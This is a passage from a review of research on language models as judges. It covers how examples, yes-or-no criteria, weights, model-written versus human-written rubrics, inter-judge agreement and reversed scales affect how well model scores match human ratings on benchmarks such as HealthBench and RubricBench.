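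This is 0.71 if half the answers are yes and 0.57 if 80% are. So a tau of 0.464 on these questions may reflect judgments at least as good as those behind the 0.536 on the overall scale.

Aggregation matters when the share of yes answers replaces an overall score. GPT-4o's share of yes answers, from separate calls, had a tau of 0.474 with the experts' overall scores, compared with 0.536 for its own overall score. For Llama, the figures were 0.421 and 0.470. But the experts' yes-or-no answers reached only 0.534 when the team combined them in the same way, so even a judge that gave exactly the same answers as the experts would have done no better than GPT-4o's overall score.

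Disagreement among the experts also limits these results. GPT-4o's overall scores had a tau of 0.792 on responses that all three experts scored the same. Tau fell to 0.559 where only two experts agreed and to 0.220 where all three differed.

### The number and choice of examples

Prometheus had no scored examples because its prompt had little room for them, but newer models can take hundreds. More examples tend to make a judge more consistent. Zheng and colleagues measured how often a judge gave the same verdict after they swapped the order of two answers, and found that examples raised Claude-v1's consistency from 23.8% to 63.7%. The examples also made GPT-4 more consistent, but its agreement with people stayed about the same.

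Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, asked GPT-4o to rate another model's answers to school maths problems from 1 to 10, giving it up to 128 examples. Without examples, nearly half of GPT-4o's ratings differed between two runs. The runs agreed more often when GPT-4o was given more examples with ratings and explanations. Adding examples without ratings or explanations had almost no effect.

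But GPT-4o had written those ratings and explanations in earlier runs without examples, so the experiment may show only that a judge becomes more consistent when given more of its own past decisions. GPT-4o also judged whether the new evaluations were better than the old ones, so the results are not evidence of closer agreement with people.

Studies that did use human scores found smaller and less regular effects. The 2025 paper *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* added one example for each possible label, choosing examples that people had agreed on, and reported that this barely improved agreement, with a few exceptions. One was the fluency of news summaries, where Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement rose from 4.5% to 35.57%.

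Rao and Callison-Burch removed three examples from the prompt for grading synthetic chatbot conversations. Accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points for Gemini-3-Flash and 2.7 for GPT-5.4-nano, but rose by 2.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each version only once, so differences this small may be random. The choice of judge mattered far more: with examples, accuracy was 60.4% for Gemini and 19.4% for Llama.

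Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Their longer prompts added both examples and detailed instructions, so their effects cannot be separated. When the models rated how positive or negative a sentence was, Krippendorff's alpha with human ratings was about 0.96 whatever the prompt. For toxicity, on which people agreed less, the longest prompt raised alpha from 0.910 to 0.941.

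They also had the judges mark answers to difficult questions as right or wrong, with the correct answer in the prompt. Prompt length hardly affected accuracy, which averaged 96.5%, but it changed the kind of mistake the judges made. Accepting wrong answers accounted for 81.3% of their errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. This shift isn't visible in overall accuracy, but it could matter to someone who mainly wants to catch wrong answers.

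The choice of examples in a prompt can matter as much as their number. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a QWK of 0.25 with examples of every grade, 0.40 with only the best and worst, and 0.43 with a mixed set. The share of grades that matched exactly stayed between 22% and 26%, so the better sets mainly reduced the size of the errors.

*LLMs as Assessors* (2026), a study of how well models judge whether documents are relevant to a search, quotes earlier advice to use many examples from the same query. That advice is consistent with the difference Huynh and colleagues found between essays and instructions, but it comes from tests of a single 8-billion-parameter model. The paper also cites evidence from sentiment classification that the order of examples can affect accuracy.

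Rao and Callison-Burch balance the examples by verdict. If four out of five examples passed, the judge might infer that most answers should pass.

Examples that work well on one set of texts may not help on another. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested language models as judges of short stories, giving them 5, 7 or 10 scored examples. The best single model, Llama 3.1 70B with 7 examples, had an average rank correlation of 0.606 with readers' ratings. Using the best setup for each of five qualities, such as empathy, raised this to 0.644. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the setups and measured the result on the same stories.

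They then applied this combined judge to 60 new pairs of stories, each with one by a reasoning model and one by a model without reasoning training. The judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs, while readers gave it only 55.2% of their votes. The readers barely agreed with one another (alpha = 0.070), so no judge could have matched them closely, but the judge's almost unanimous preference for reasoning models clearly did not come from the readers.

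### Physicians' criteria in HealthBench

Despite the mixed results on InfoBench, yes-or-no criteria have become common in large benchmarks. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses them to grade medical advice. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, the benchmark contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria developed by 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries. Each criterion describes something a response should or should not do and is worth between −10 and +10 points. The judge decides only whether the response meets the criterion.

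For example, a hypothetical rubric for responses to someone who describes sudden chest pain might give 10 points for advice to call an ambulance, subtract 8 for advice to wait until morning, and give 2 for plain language. Each of these decisions may be easy for a judge, even if choosing between a 3 and a 4 for the whole response would be hard.

OpenAI compared model judges with physicians on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that this comparison covered 29,511 responses and 60,896 physician grades. The measure is macro F1, with "met" and "not met" as the two categories.

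Physicians often disagree about such criteria. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, compared models with physicians on 52 of the original conversations. The models' macro F1 was between 0.667 and 0.674, while the physicians' agreement with one another was 0.728. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) points out that 94.1% of the cases have exactly two graders, so most disagreements among physicians have no majority to settle them.

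The comparison also leaves out most of the criteria that judges apply in practice. *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench to grade the medical summaries in Google's search results, with a separate model call for each criterion. Of the 41,180 criteria it applied, 85% were written for a single conversation and were not among the 34 that OpenAI tested. A criterion about one patient's medication may be easier to judge than a general one about the right level of detail, or it may be harder because it requires more medical knowledge.

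### Two grades or three

A yes-or-no criterion gives no credit for a partial success. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, tested whether judges can handle a middle grade. Their benchmark has 101 requests for research reports and 2,593 criteria, all written by people. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5, and the judge marks it as satisfied (1), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). The score for a report is:

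score = (sum of weight × mark) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose a report fully satisfies a criterion worth 5, partially satisfies one worth 3, misses one worth 2 and makes an error worth −4. Its score is (5 + 1.5 + 0 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.25. If partial success earns no credit, the score falls to 0.10.

Nine experts graded 303 reports from three commercial research systems, and Sharma and colleagues compared the experts' marks with those of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Macro F1 ranged from 0.527 to 0.567 with three grades and from 0.717 to 0.760 with two. The team concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad ones.

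Some of this difference arises because random guessing scores higher with fewer grades. If all grades were equally common, guessing would give a macro F1 of 0.33 with three grades and 0.50 with two. Relative to guessing, the judges still did better with two grades, but the improvement is smaller than the raw difference in scores. The team also derived the two-grade results from the three-grade marks by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", which removes any disagreement between those two grades. A judge asked for a plain yes or no might draw the line elsewhere.

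The two methods ranked the three research systems in the same order. The best one, Gemini Deep Research, scored 67.7% with partial credit and 61.5% without it.

Sharma and colleagues also tested short examples inside the criteria. These were a few words in brackets naming, for instance, a suitable study or policy, rather than a scored response. They raised macro F1 by 0.012 to 0.028 with two grades and by 0.025 to 0.036 with three. Such examples may work partly as a small reference answer, since they show the judge what acceptable content looks like.

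Having a language model lengthen the criteria with qualifications and examples had the opposite effect. When the judge chose between two grades, macro F1 fell from 0.721–0.760 to 0.508–0.564, not far above guessing. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the longer versions changed the meaning or emphasis of the criteria. If the experts had graded the reports against the original wording, even a judge that followed the new wording perfectly would have disagreed with them. More careful rewriting, such as changing only the disputed clauses, may avoid this problem.

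### Weighting the criteria

The more criteria a rubric has, the more the final score depends on their weights. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France, where a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing can score higher than a plain "Paris". If the fact, the heading and the closing have equal weight, the wrong answer scores 0.67 and the right answer 0.33. If the fact has three times the weight of each style criterion, the right answer scores 0.6 and the wrong answer 0.4.

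Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem. If three criteria all reward a clear recommendation, a response with one gets credit for it three times.

Experts set the weights by hand in HealthBench and ResearchRubrics. Yang and colleagues instead had GPT-4.1 compare the criteria two at a time and pick the more important one for the question. They calculated weights from these comparisons and tested them on six sets of response pairs with known preferences. Accuracy at choosing the preferred response was higher than with equal weights on all six, by 0.013 to 0.042. On RubricBench, it rose from 0.771 to 0.795. Asking the model directly for a list of weights changed accuracy by less than 0.01 in either direction.

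The gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose some settings separately for each dataset. The method also needs two comparisons for every pair of criteria, one in each order. For a rubric with 26 criteria, about the average in ResearchRubrics, that means at least 650 model calls per question, although the resulting weights can be reused for every response to that question.

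## Rubrics written or rewritten by language models

Writing rubrics by hand is slow, so many evaluation systems use a language model to write them. GPT-4 wrote most of the rubrics that trained Prometheus. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment on BiGGen Bench, rubrics that two strong judges wrote for themselves gave a little over 40% of the improvement that human-written rubrics did.

Studies from 2026 found a wider gap on harder material, where judges did far better with a person's rubric than with their own, largely because their own often left out the requirement that decided the case. Training on human preferences produced better rubrics. Rewriting a rubric so that several judges agreed with one another did not detectably increase their agreement with people.

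### The same judges with three kinds of rubric

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) compared judges that had no rubric, one they wrote themselves, or one written by humans. The benchmark's 1,147 pairs of responses come from existing collections of human preferences and cover chat, coding, science and maths, instruction following, and safety.

The team kept only difficult pairs. In some, the instruction has several requirements, not all of them stated. In others, the worse response looks better because it is at least 1.5 times as long, more neatly formatted or more confident. A third group consists of pairs on which judge models made two or more reasoning errors.

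Annotators then wrote a rubric for each instruction without seeing the responses. Most rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria, including requirements the instruction only implies, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. Two annotators worked independently on each rubric, and a senior reviewer merged their versions and removed anything subjective or inessential.

Zhang and colleagues summarise their results as 40 to 47% accuracy for earlier judges and reward models (models trained to predict human preferences) and about 58% for systems that first write a rubric. In the full results, however, FARE-20B reached 54.5% without writing a rubric, and some rubric-writing systems reached only about 45%. Comparing the same judge with and without a rubric shows the rubric's effect more clearly.

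| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Without a rubric, two judges did worse than the 50% that guessing would give, which is possible because the team had chosen many pairs in which the worse response looks better.

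On average, the judges' own rubrics raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, and human-written rubrics raised it by another 26.4. Almost half of the gain from the judges' own rubrics came from DeepSeek-v3.2. The other six judges gained 3.5 points on average.

Even that small gain may depend on the prompt. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five judges on the same benchmark and found an average accuracy of 57.4% without a rubric and 57.3% with rubrics the judges wrote themselves. GPT-4o-mini scored 56.1% without a rubric in their test but 40.2% in the original one, presumably because the two teams used different prompts or handled unusable verdicts differently. But Sun and colleagues also found a large benefit from human-written rubrics, which brought GPT-OSS-120B to 83.1%.

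Zhang and colleagues also had two experienced annotators judge 100 of the pairs, to check whether people could do better with a generated rubric. The annotators were right 92% of the time with the human-written rubrics but only 61% with Gemini's rubrics. Gemini's own accuracy fell from 83% to 54%. The main fault was in the rubrics, since people who had to follow them also often chose the wrong response.

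### A missing requirement

One instruction in RubricBench reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. One response asks for the rate, and the other assumes 3% and calculates a total.

| | Human-written rubric | Generated rubric |
|---|---|---|
| What it requires | Point out the missing information, avoid calculating from guesses, and ask the user | Calculate correctly from the assumed values |
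| Response that asks for the rate | Accept | Reject, because it gives no figure |
| Response that assumes 3% | Reject | Accept |

The answer depends heavily on the missing rate. If the user means a single deposit with yearly compounding, 120,000 grows to about 291,000 at 3% and 519,000 at 5%. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic but not whether the question can be answered. Some users might prefer an estimate with a stated assumption, but in this case the human preference was for the response that asked for clarification.

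As on BiGGen Bench, the gap between generated and human-written rubrics was largest on safety. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, one method reached 25.3% accuracy on safety pairs with the rubrics it generated and 91.3% with human-written ones. A judge using a rubric that lists what the user asked for will penalise a refusal for leaving everything out.

Zhang and colleagues matched the generated criteria to the human-written ones. The five methods they tested recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion. They call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, but that word is too harsh for some of them, because the matching was strict and a sensible criterion could fail to match if it was broader than the human one.

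Longer or more numerous rubrics did not solve the problem. When GPT-4o-mini generated 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. Repeated revision also made little difference. By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with just two criteria picked at random from each human-written rubric, and 85.3% with eight.

### Rubrics that lowered accuracy

A generated rubric can also be worse than none. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4o's accuracy on *JudgeBench* fell from 55.6% to 42.9% when it used rubrics it had written from the instruction alone. When GPT-4o could also read eight sample responses before writing the rubric, accuracy rose to 66.8%.

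The next table shows each judge's accuracy on *JudgeBench*, whose questions have correct answers, and on a set of human votes from Chatbot Arena. Each judge wrote its own rubrics.

| Basis for the rubric | GPT-4o, *JudgeBench* | GPT-4o, human votes | Llama 3.1 405B, *JudgeBench* | Llama 3.1 405B, human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Instruction only | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
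| Instruction and sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| The same, split and filtered (RRD) | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Ties may explain part of the drop in the second row. These judges check each criterion separately and add up the weights of those a response meets. If the criteria are so general that both responses meet all of them, the responses tie.

The last row shows the team's own method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), which works as follows:

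1. A model reads the instruction and eight sample responses and proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones.
3. The method removes criteria that overlap with others, and criteria that favour answers from a weak model (Llama 3 8B) over answers from a stronger one (GPT-4o).
4. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals. The remaining criteria then receive weights that allow for how often they give the same verdict.

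On *JudgeBench*, this increased the average rubric from about 7 criteria to about 20. More criteria help only if they add different information, and Shen and colleagues show why with an upper limit on the probability of a wrong verdict. In simplified form, it is:

P(wrong) ≤ exp(−½ × (wᵀμ)² ÷ (wᵀΣw))

Here w contains the weights, μ measures how strongly each criterion's verdicts favour the better response, and Σ contains the variances and covariances of the criteria's errors. Suppose m criteria are equally good and equally weighted, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The fraction in the formula is then m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) times its value for a single criterion.

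Ten criteria with unrelated errors are worth ten times as much as one. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5, they are worth only 10 ÷ 5.5 = 1.8 times as much, and even a thousand criteria are worth less than twice as much as one.

The sample responses probably did more than improve the choice of criteria. Half of them came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than GPT-4o. RRD reached 62.3% on *JudgeBench* with samples only from GPT-4o, compared with 72.4% with samples only from Gemini. Because *JudgeBench* questions have right answers, criteria based on Gemini's responses may have given the judge the answer, much as a reference answer would. On human votes, where this should matter less, the gain over no rubric was 6.6 points, compared with 17.7 on *JudgeBench*.

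RRD also did much less well when another team, Sun and colleagues, reproduced it on RubricBench. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it reached 57.6%, compared with 55.2% without a rubric and 59.0% with a simple rubric of the judge's own.

### Learning criteria from human preferences

A model that writes a rubric from the instruction alone must predict which requirement will separate a good response from a bad one. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to predict this better, using rubrics derived from pairs of responses in which the better one was already known.

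In one of their examples, the task is to put "I was delighted to hear from you" into the negative. The preferred response is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you". A language model reads both and writes criteria that explain the preference. Explicit requirements, such as using the negative form, become "hard rules", while more general qualities, such as keeping the original sentence's structure, become "principles".

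The same model then judges the pair with the new rubric, and the team discards the rubric if the verdict doesn't match the known preference. As with FARE's critiques, a faulty rubric can pass this check if the model's verdict happens to be right. Many of the preferences came from other models or automatic checks, so a matching verdict doesn't always mean agreement with a person.

One copy of Qwen3 8B was trained to write rubrics from the instruction alone, and another was trained to judge with them. On ten tests of choosing the better response, the pair averaged 70.1%, compared with 57.7% for the original model doing both jobs. A majority vote over five judgments raised the pair's average to 73.0%. Training improved both the writer and the judge, so the gain did not come from the rubrics alone.

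In another of the team's comparisons, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged, both without this training. Average accuracy rose from 64.9% without rubrics to 71.3% with them, but nearly half the gain came from a single test of very precise instructions, where accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5%. On ordinary chat, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 79.6%. Generated rubrics seem most useful when the instruction states the deciding requirement, such as a limit on the number of paragraphs, and the judge would otherwise overlook it.

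Sun and colleagues took the idea of learning from preferences further. Their method, Support Vector Rubrics (SVR), builds a shared bank of about 1,000 criteria instead of writing a new rubric each time. A model proposes criteria that distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one in many pairs, then looks for more where the current criteria give a wrong or narrow verdict. For a new instruction x, a small network selects six criteria without seeing the responses. The method then calculates a margin between responses A and B:

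margin = sum of αᵢ(x) × wᵢ × zᵢ

The judge's verdict on criterion i is zᵢ, which is positive if A does better and negative if B does. The learned weight wᵢ reflects how useful the criterion is in general, and αᵢ(x) reflects how relevant it is to this instruction. A positive margin means A wins.

SVR reached 82.8% accuracy on RubricBench with GPT-OSS-120B, almost the same as the 83.1% with human-written rubrics. With equal weights instead of learned ones, the same six criteria gave only 64.3%. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning how much each criterion matters, which a rubric's wording may not convey.

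The bank also worked with four judges that were not used to build it, with accuracies between 77.4% and 82.4%. *GenRubric* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained to write rubrics, which still outperformed their untrained versions when a different judge applied the criteria.

Although their accuracy was nearly equal, SVR and the human-written rubrics used different criteria and led to different results on 27% of the pairs, with each right in about half of those cases. In one pair, the user wanted a polished version of a personal statement. SVR favoured a neat list of suggestions over the rewritten text, because none of its selected criteria checked whether the response had done the task. SVR also remained behind on safety, at 83.8% compared with 92.5%.

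The RubricBench result may also be somewhat inflated, because Sun and colleagues trained SVR on HelpSteer3, one of the collections that RubricBench draws on. They removed training examples that shared long word sequences with the test, but the remaining examples may still reflect the same annotators' preferences. On three broader benchmarks, SVR averaged 87.2%, almost the same as GPT-OSS-120B without a rubric (87.0%). The judge's own rubrics lowered its average to 78.5%.

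### Consistent scores that differ from people's

A model that can't reliably guess what people want might still apply its own criteria consistently. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, February 2026) tested this with a procedure called GER-Eval. Five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, wrote criteria for four kinds of text, with a definition and a scale for each criterion. They then scored texts with their own criteria and, separately, with the datasets' human-written ones.

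To measure consistency, the team had each model score the texts twice, with and without scored examples in the prompt, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. The table gives averages over the five models. The last column shows how closely the scores without examples matched human scores.

| Texts | Consistency, model's own criteria | Consistency, human-written criteria | Correlation with people, human-written criteria |
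|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations (USR) | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Chatbot answers (HelpSteer2) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Biomedical summaries (SumPubMed) | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.16 |

The models reproduced their own scores much more closely than they matched human scores. On news summaries, model-written criteria gave the most consistent scores, but consistency did not predict agreement with humans. With human-written criteria, GPT-4o's scores for biomedical summaries had a consistency of 0.73 but a correlation of only 0.14 with human scores.

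Siro and colleagues conclude that models understand their own criteria better than human-written ones. The figures don't clearly support this, because the models were more consistent with human-written criteria on three of the four datasets. The last column also doesn't show how well the models' own criteria match human judgment, because the models used human-written criteria there.

The team also had the models apply criteria written by another model. On conversations, agreement between the models (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.73 to 0.81 with Llama's criteria and 0.39 to 0.78 with GPT-4o's. On biomedical summaries, it was between −0.11 and 0.18. Most of the criteria had familiar names such as accuracy, coherence and relevance, but the models still disagreed when judging also required specialist knowledge.

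### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

When judges disagree, the rubric may be unclear, and a model could find and rewrite the unclear clauses without new human scores. Han and Kim tested this in October 2026 (*Agreement Without Alignment*). Their panel consisted of Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They used news summaries from SummEval, medical conversations from HealthBench and chatbot replies from USR. The starting rubrics were the original instructions for human raters.

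Claude Opus 5.5 was also the editor. It split each SummEval and USR rubric into separate clauses. HealthBench already had 34 separate criteria, bringing the total to 75. The judges then marked each clause as passed or failed on a fifth of the data, which the researchers had set aside for this purpose.

For each clause, the researchers counted how many pairs of judges disagreed. Five judges form ten pairs, so a three-to-two split means six of the ten disagree. The researchers then selected the most disputed clauses in each rubric, up to half of the total and at most five. The editor rewrote these after reading the judges' reasons and the texts they disagreed on. Where possible, it also attached examples that all five judges had passed or failed.

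This changed 23 clauses. As a control, the editor also rewrote 23 clauses chosen at random from the unselected ones, in the same way. The control helps show whether any rise in agreement came from choosing disputed clauses or from rewriting or adding examples in general. The full experiment, which also included a simple rewrite and some published prompts, took 129,770 requests to the judges.

The table gives the change in agreement, with a 95% interval in brackets. Human agreement is the agreement between people's scores and the combined scores of the five judges. It was measured with Kendall's tau for SummEval, macro F1 for HealthBench and Spearman's correlation for USR.

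| Dataset | Inter-judge alpha, compared with the original rubric | Inter-judge alpha, compared with the control | Human agreement, compared with the original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

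On SummEval, agreement among the judges clearly increased after the editor rewrote the disputed clauses, and the control shows that the choice of clauses mattered. Agreement with the experts did not detectably change, but the interval includes both a small improvement and a slightly larger loss, so the effect may not have been zero.

The other two datasets provide weaker evidence about the method. On HealthBench, the five rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the test items, so they could change the overall result only a little. Human agreement fell on HealthBench and alpha rose on USR, but neither change was significant after correction for the nine main comparisons.

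On all three datasets, the control rubrics gave slightly higher agreement with people than the rubrics whose disputed clauses were rewritten, by 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012. These differences could each be due to chance, but they give no reason to think that the rewriting that most increased agreement between judges was also the best for agreement with people.

Three of the five judges were Claude models, like the editor, so the new wording might have suited them especially well. That is unlikely to explain the whole SummEval result, because average agreement, measured by a weighted kappa, rose more among the three small judges, each from a different company (0.578 to 0.654), than among the three Claude models (0.707 to 0.757).

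### Why agreement between judges can be misleading

Before the main experiment, Han and Kim tested two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on a HealthBench criterion under which a response should fail if it asks the user for more information. The test response consisted only of such questions. Both judges wrongly marked the criterion as met, even though Haiku had correctly explained that the response should fail.

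An unclear clause can lead to the same outcome without an outright mistake. Suppose a rubric says that a news summary should include only important details, and the judges disagree about whether a victim's age is important. If an editor added that ages are unimportant, all the judges would penalise summaries that mention them. If the experts had considered ages important, the judges would now agree on a standard the experts did not use.

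A simple model shows how this affects the numbers. Suppose that each judge's score is:

X = aH + bS + cE

In this model, a judge's score is aH + bS + cE, where H is the human score, S is a preference that all the judges share but people do not, and E is an error specific to that judge. H, S and E are independent, each has a variance of 1, and a² + b² + c² = 1. The correlation between two judges' scores is then a² + b², and the correlation between one judge's score and the human score is a. With n judges, the correlation between their average score and the human score is a ÷ √(a² + b² + c² ÷ n).

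Suppose rewriting a clause replaces some of the judges' individual errors with a shared interpretation, so b rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while a stays at 0.6.

| Correlation | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Between two judges | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Between one judge and people | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Between the average of five judges and people | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The judges agree more with each other, but none of them is closer to the human scores. The panel's average is further from the human scores, because averaging cancels errors that differ between judges but not errors they share. These numbers are invented, and the measured change on SummEval was much smaller. A rewrite could also increase a, in which case both kinds of agreement could improve. The judges' scores alone can't show which has happened.

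Han and Kim therefore suggest using disagreement between judges only to find unclear clauses. They recommend using a small set of human scores, or the instructions that the original annotators received, to decide what those clauses should mean. In their experiment, that would have meant settling 23 of 75 clauses.

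## Whether judges follow the level descriptions or the numbers

Rewriting a clause in a rubric changes the criteria, so a judge's scores should change too. Changing only the numbers should not affect which description the judge matches to a response. If the description of an excellent response moves from 5 to 1, a judge that follows the descriptions will give an excellent response a 1.

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (November 2026), Chanwoo Kim, Doyun Kim and colleagues tested whether seven judges followed the level descriptions or the numbers. The judges mostly followed the descriptions, but the usual meaning of the numbers also affected their scores, especially those of GPT-4o-mini. Other researchers have changed the labels, the range of the scale and the order of the descriptions. These changes alter many individual scores but often have little effect on overall agreement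 with people.

### Turning the scale upside down

Scale reversal keeps the level descriptions but reverses their numbers, so that 1 is best and 5 is worst. A program then converts each reversed score s back to the normal scale as 6 − s, or 11 − s on a scale from 1 to 10.

In the invented rubric for an email to a manager, "Formal, apart from one or two casual phrases" earns a 4. On the reversed scale, it earns a 2. The table shows how two imaginary judges would score such an email.

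| Judge | Normal scale | Reversed scale | Reversed score after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the descriptions | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Keeps to the same number | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A real judge may also give a different score for no reason connected with the scale. Chanwoo Kim and colleagues ran their judges at a temperature of 0, but even then the judges didn't always repeat their scores. So each judge graded every response twice on the normal scale and once on the reversed one. The effect of reversal is the difference between two rates of exact agreement:

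deficit = agreement between the two normal runs − agreement between a normal run and the converted reversed run

On SummEval, the set of news summaries, Google's Gemma-4-31B repeated its own score 97.7% of the time and agreed across directions 80.8% of the time, a deficit of 0.169. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%, a deficit of about 0.04.

Without the repeat run, Gemma and GPT-5.4 would look almost equally reliable. Of the seven judges, Gemma ranked second on agreement across directions but sixth on deficit. GPT-5.4 changed nearly 14% of its scores even when the prompt stayed the same, so reversal accounts for little of its disagreement.

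### Results for seven judges

The team tested the judges on five benchmarks, for a total of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. The deficit was positive in 34 combinations and zero in the other. In 30 combinations, it was above 0.02, the researchers' threshold for a practically significant effect.

The next table gives the deficits on the two benchmarks with human scores.

| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen Bench |
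|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.249 | 0.242 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.169 | 0.123 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.077 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.049 | 0.064 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.042 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.027 | 0.053 |

BiGGen Bench is the better test of level descriptions because it has a separate rubric for each question. The SummEval prompt described only the ends of the scale, as "very poor" and "excellent". The average deficit was similar on both (0.082 on BiGGen Bench and 0.094 on SummEval), so full descriptions didn't prevent the problem, although the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

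GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 seem to have graded only a sample of BiGGen Bench, since their agreement rates all match whole numbers of judgments out of 120. GPT-5-mini's deficit of 0.008 would then be a single judgment, and its 95% interval extends to 0.100. GPT-4o-mini's deficit of 0.242 would be 29 judgments, far too many to be due to chance.

A larger model was not necessarily more robust. Qwen3.5-122B had a larger deficit than Qwen3.5-27B on four of the five benchmarks.

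The size of the deficit also varied by criterion. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on consistency, which is whether a summary's facts match the article. On BiGGen Bench, theory of mind was among the three most affected capabilities for six judges, while grounding was the least affected on average. Chanwoo Kim and colleagues suggest that judges are steadier when they can check a response against a text. This explanation is incomplete, because safety was the second most affected capability despite its fairly explicit criteria.

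### What reversal shows about reading a rubric

If a judge ignored the descriptions and gave a response the same number in both directions, its scores would agree only when that number was 3, because reversing the scale turns a score of s into 6 − s. On BiGGen Bench, even GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed across directions 70% of the time. Unless it gave most responses a 3, it must have followed the reversed descriptions in many cases.

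The deficit doesn't show why a judge failed in the other cases. In ordinary text, 5 out of 5 almost always means excellent. A judge could apply the rubric correctly in its critique and then revert to the usual meaning when it gives the number. People make the same mistake on forms with reversed scales. On a normal scale, the usual meaning matches the descriptions, so the mistake might never happen.

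The prompts could also have confused the judges. Besides the rubric, the normal BiGGen Bench prompt labels the reference answer as a 5 and includes an instruction to reserve 5 for responses with no notable flaw. Unless all such lines change with the scale, the instructions contradict one another. The paper prints only the normal versions of the prompts.

If the reversed scale were simply harder to use, it should produce less consistent or less accurate scores. Chanwoo Kim and colleagues checked consistency by running GPT-4o-mini twice in each direction on part of SummEval. The model repeated its score 90.2% of the time on the normal scale and 86.6% on the reversed one, but its scores agreed across directions only 65.0% of the time. The reversed scale was slightly less repeatable, but agreement across directions was still 23.4 percentage points below the average of the two repeat rates, compared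 with 25.2 points below the normal scale's rate alone.

For the four open models, the team also compared human scores with those from two normal runs, two reversed runs, and one of each. Subtracting the published differences shows that the normal and reversed pairs were within 0.01 of each other in Kendall's tau for every model on both SummEval and BiGGen Bench. Reversal changed these models' individual scores without making them clearly worse. GPT-4o-mini, which had the largest deficits in the table, was not included in this comparison.

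### Averaging the two directions

The researchers also averaged the normal score and the converted reversed score. Compared with a single normal run, this raised agreement with people in 13 of 14 cases, by 0.003 to 0.040 in Kendall's tau. The interval for the largest gain, from GPT-4o-mini on BiGGen Bench, included zero.

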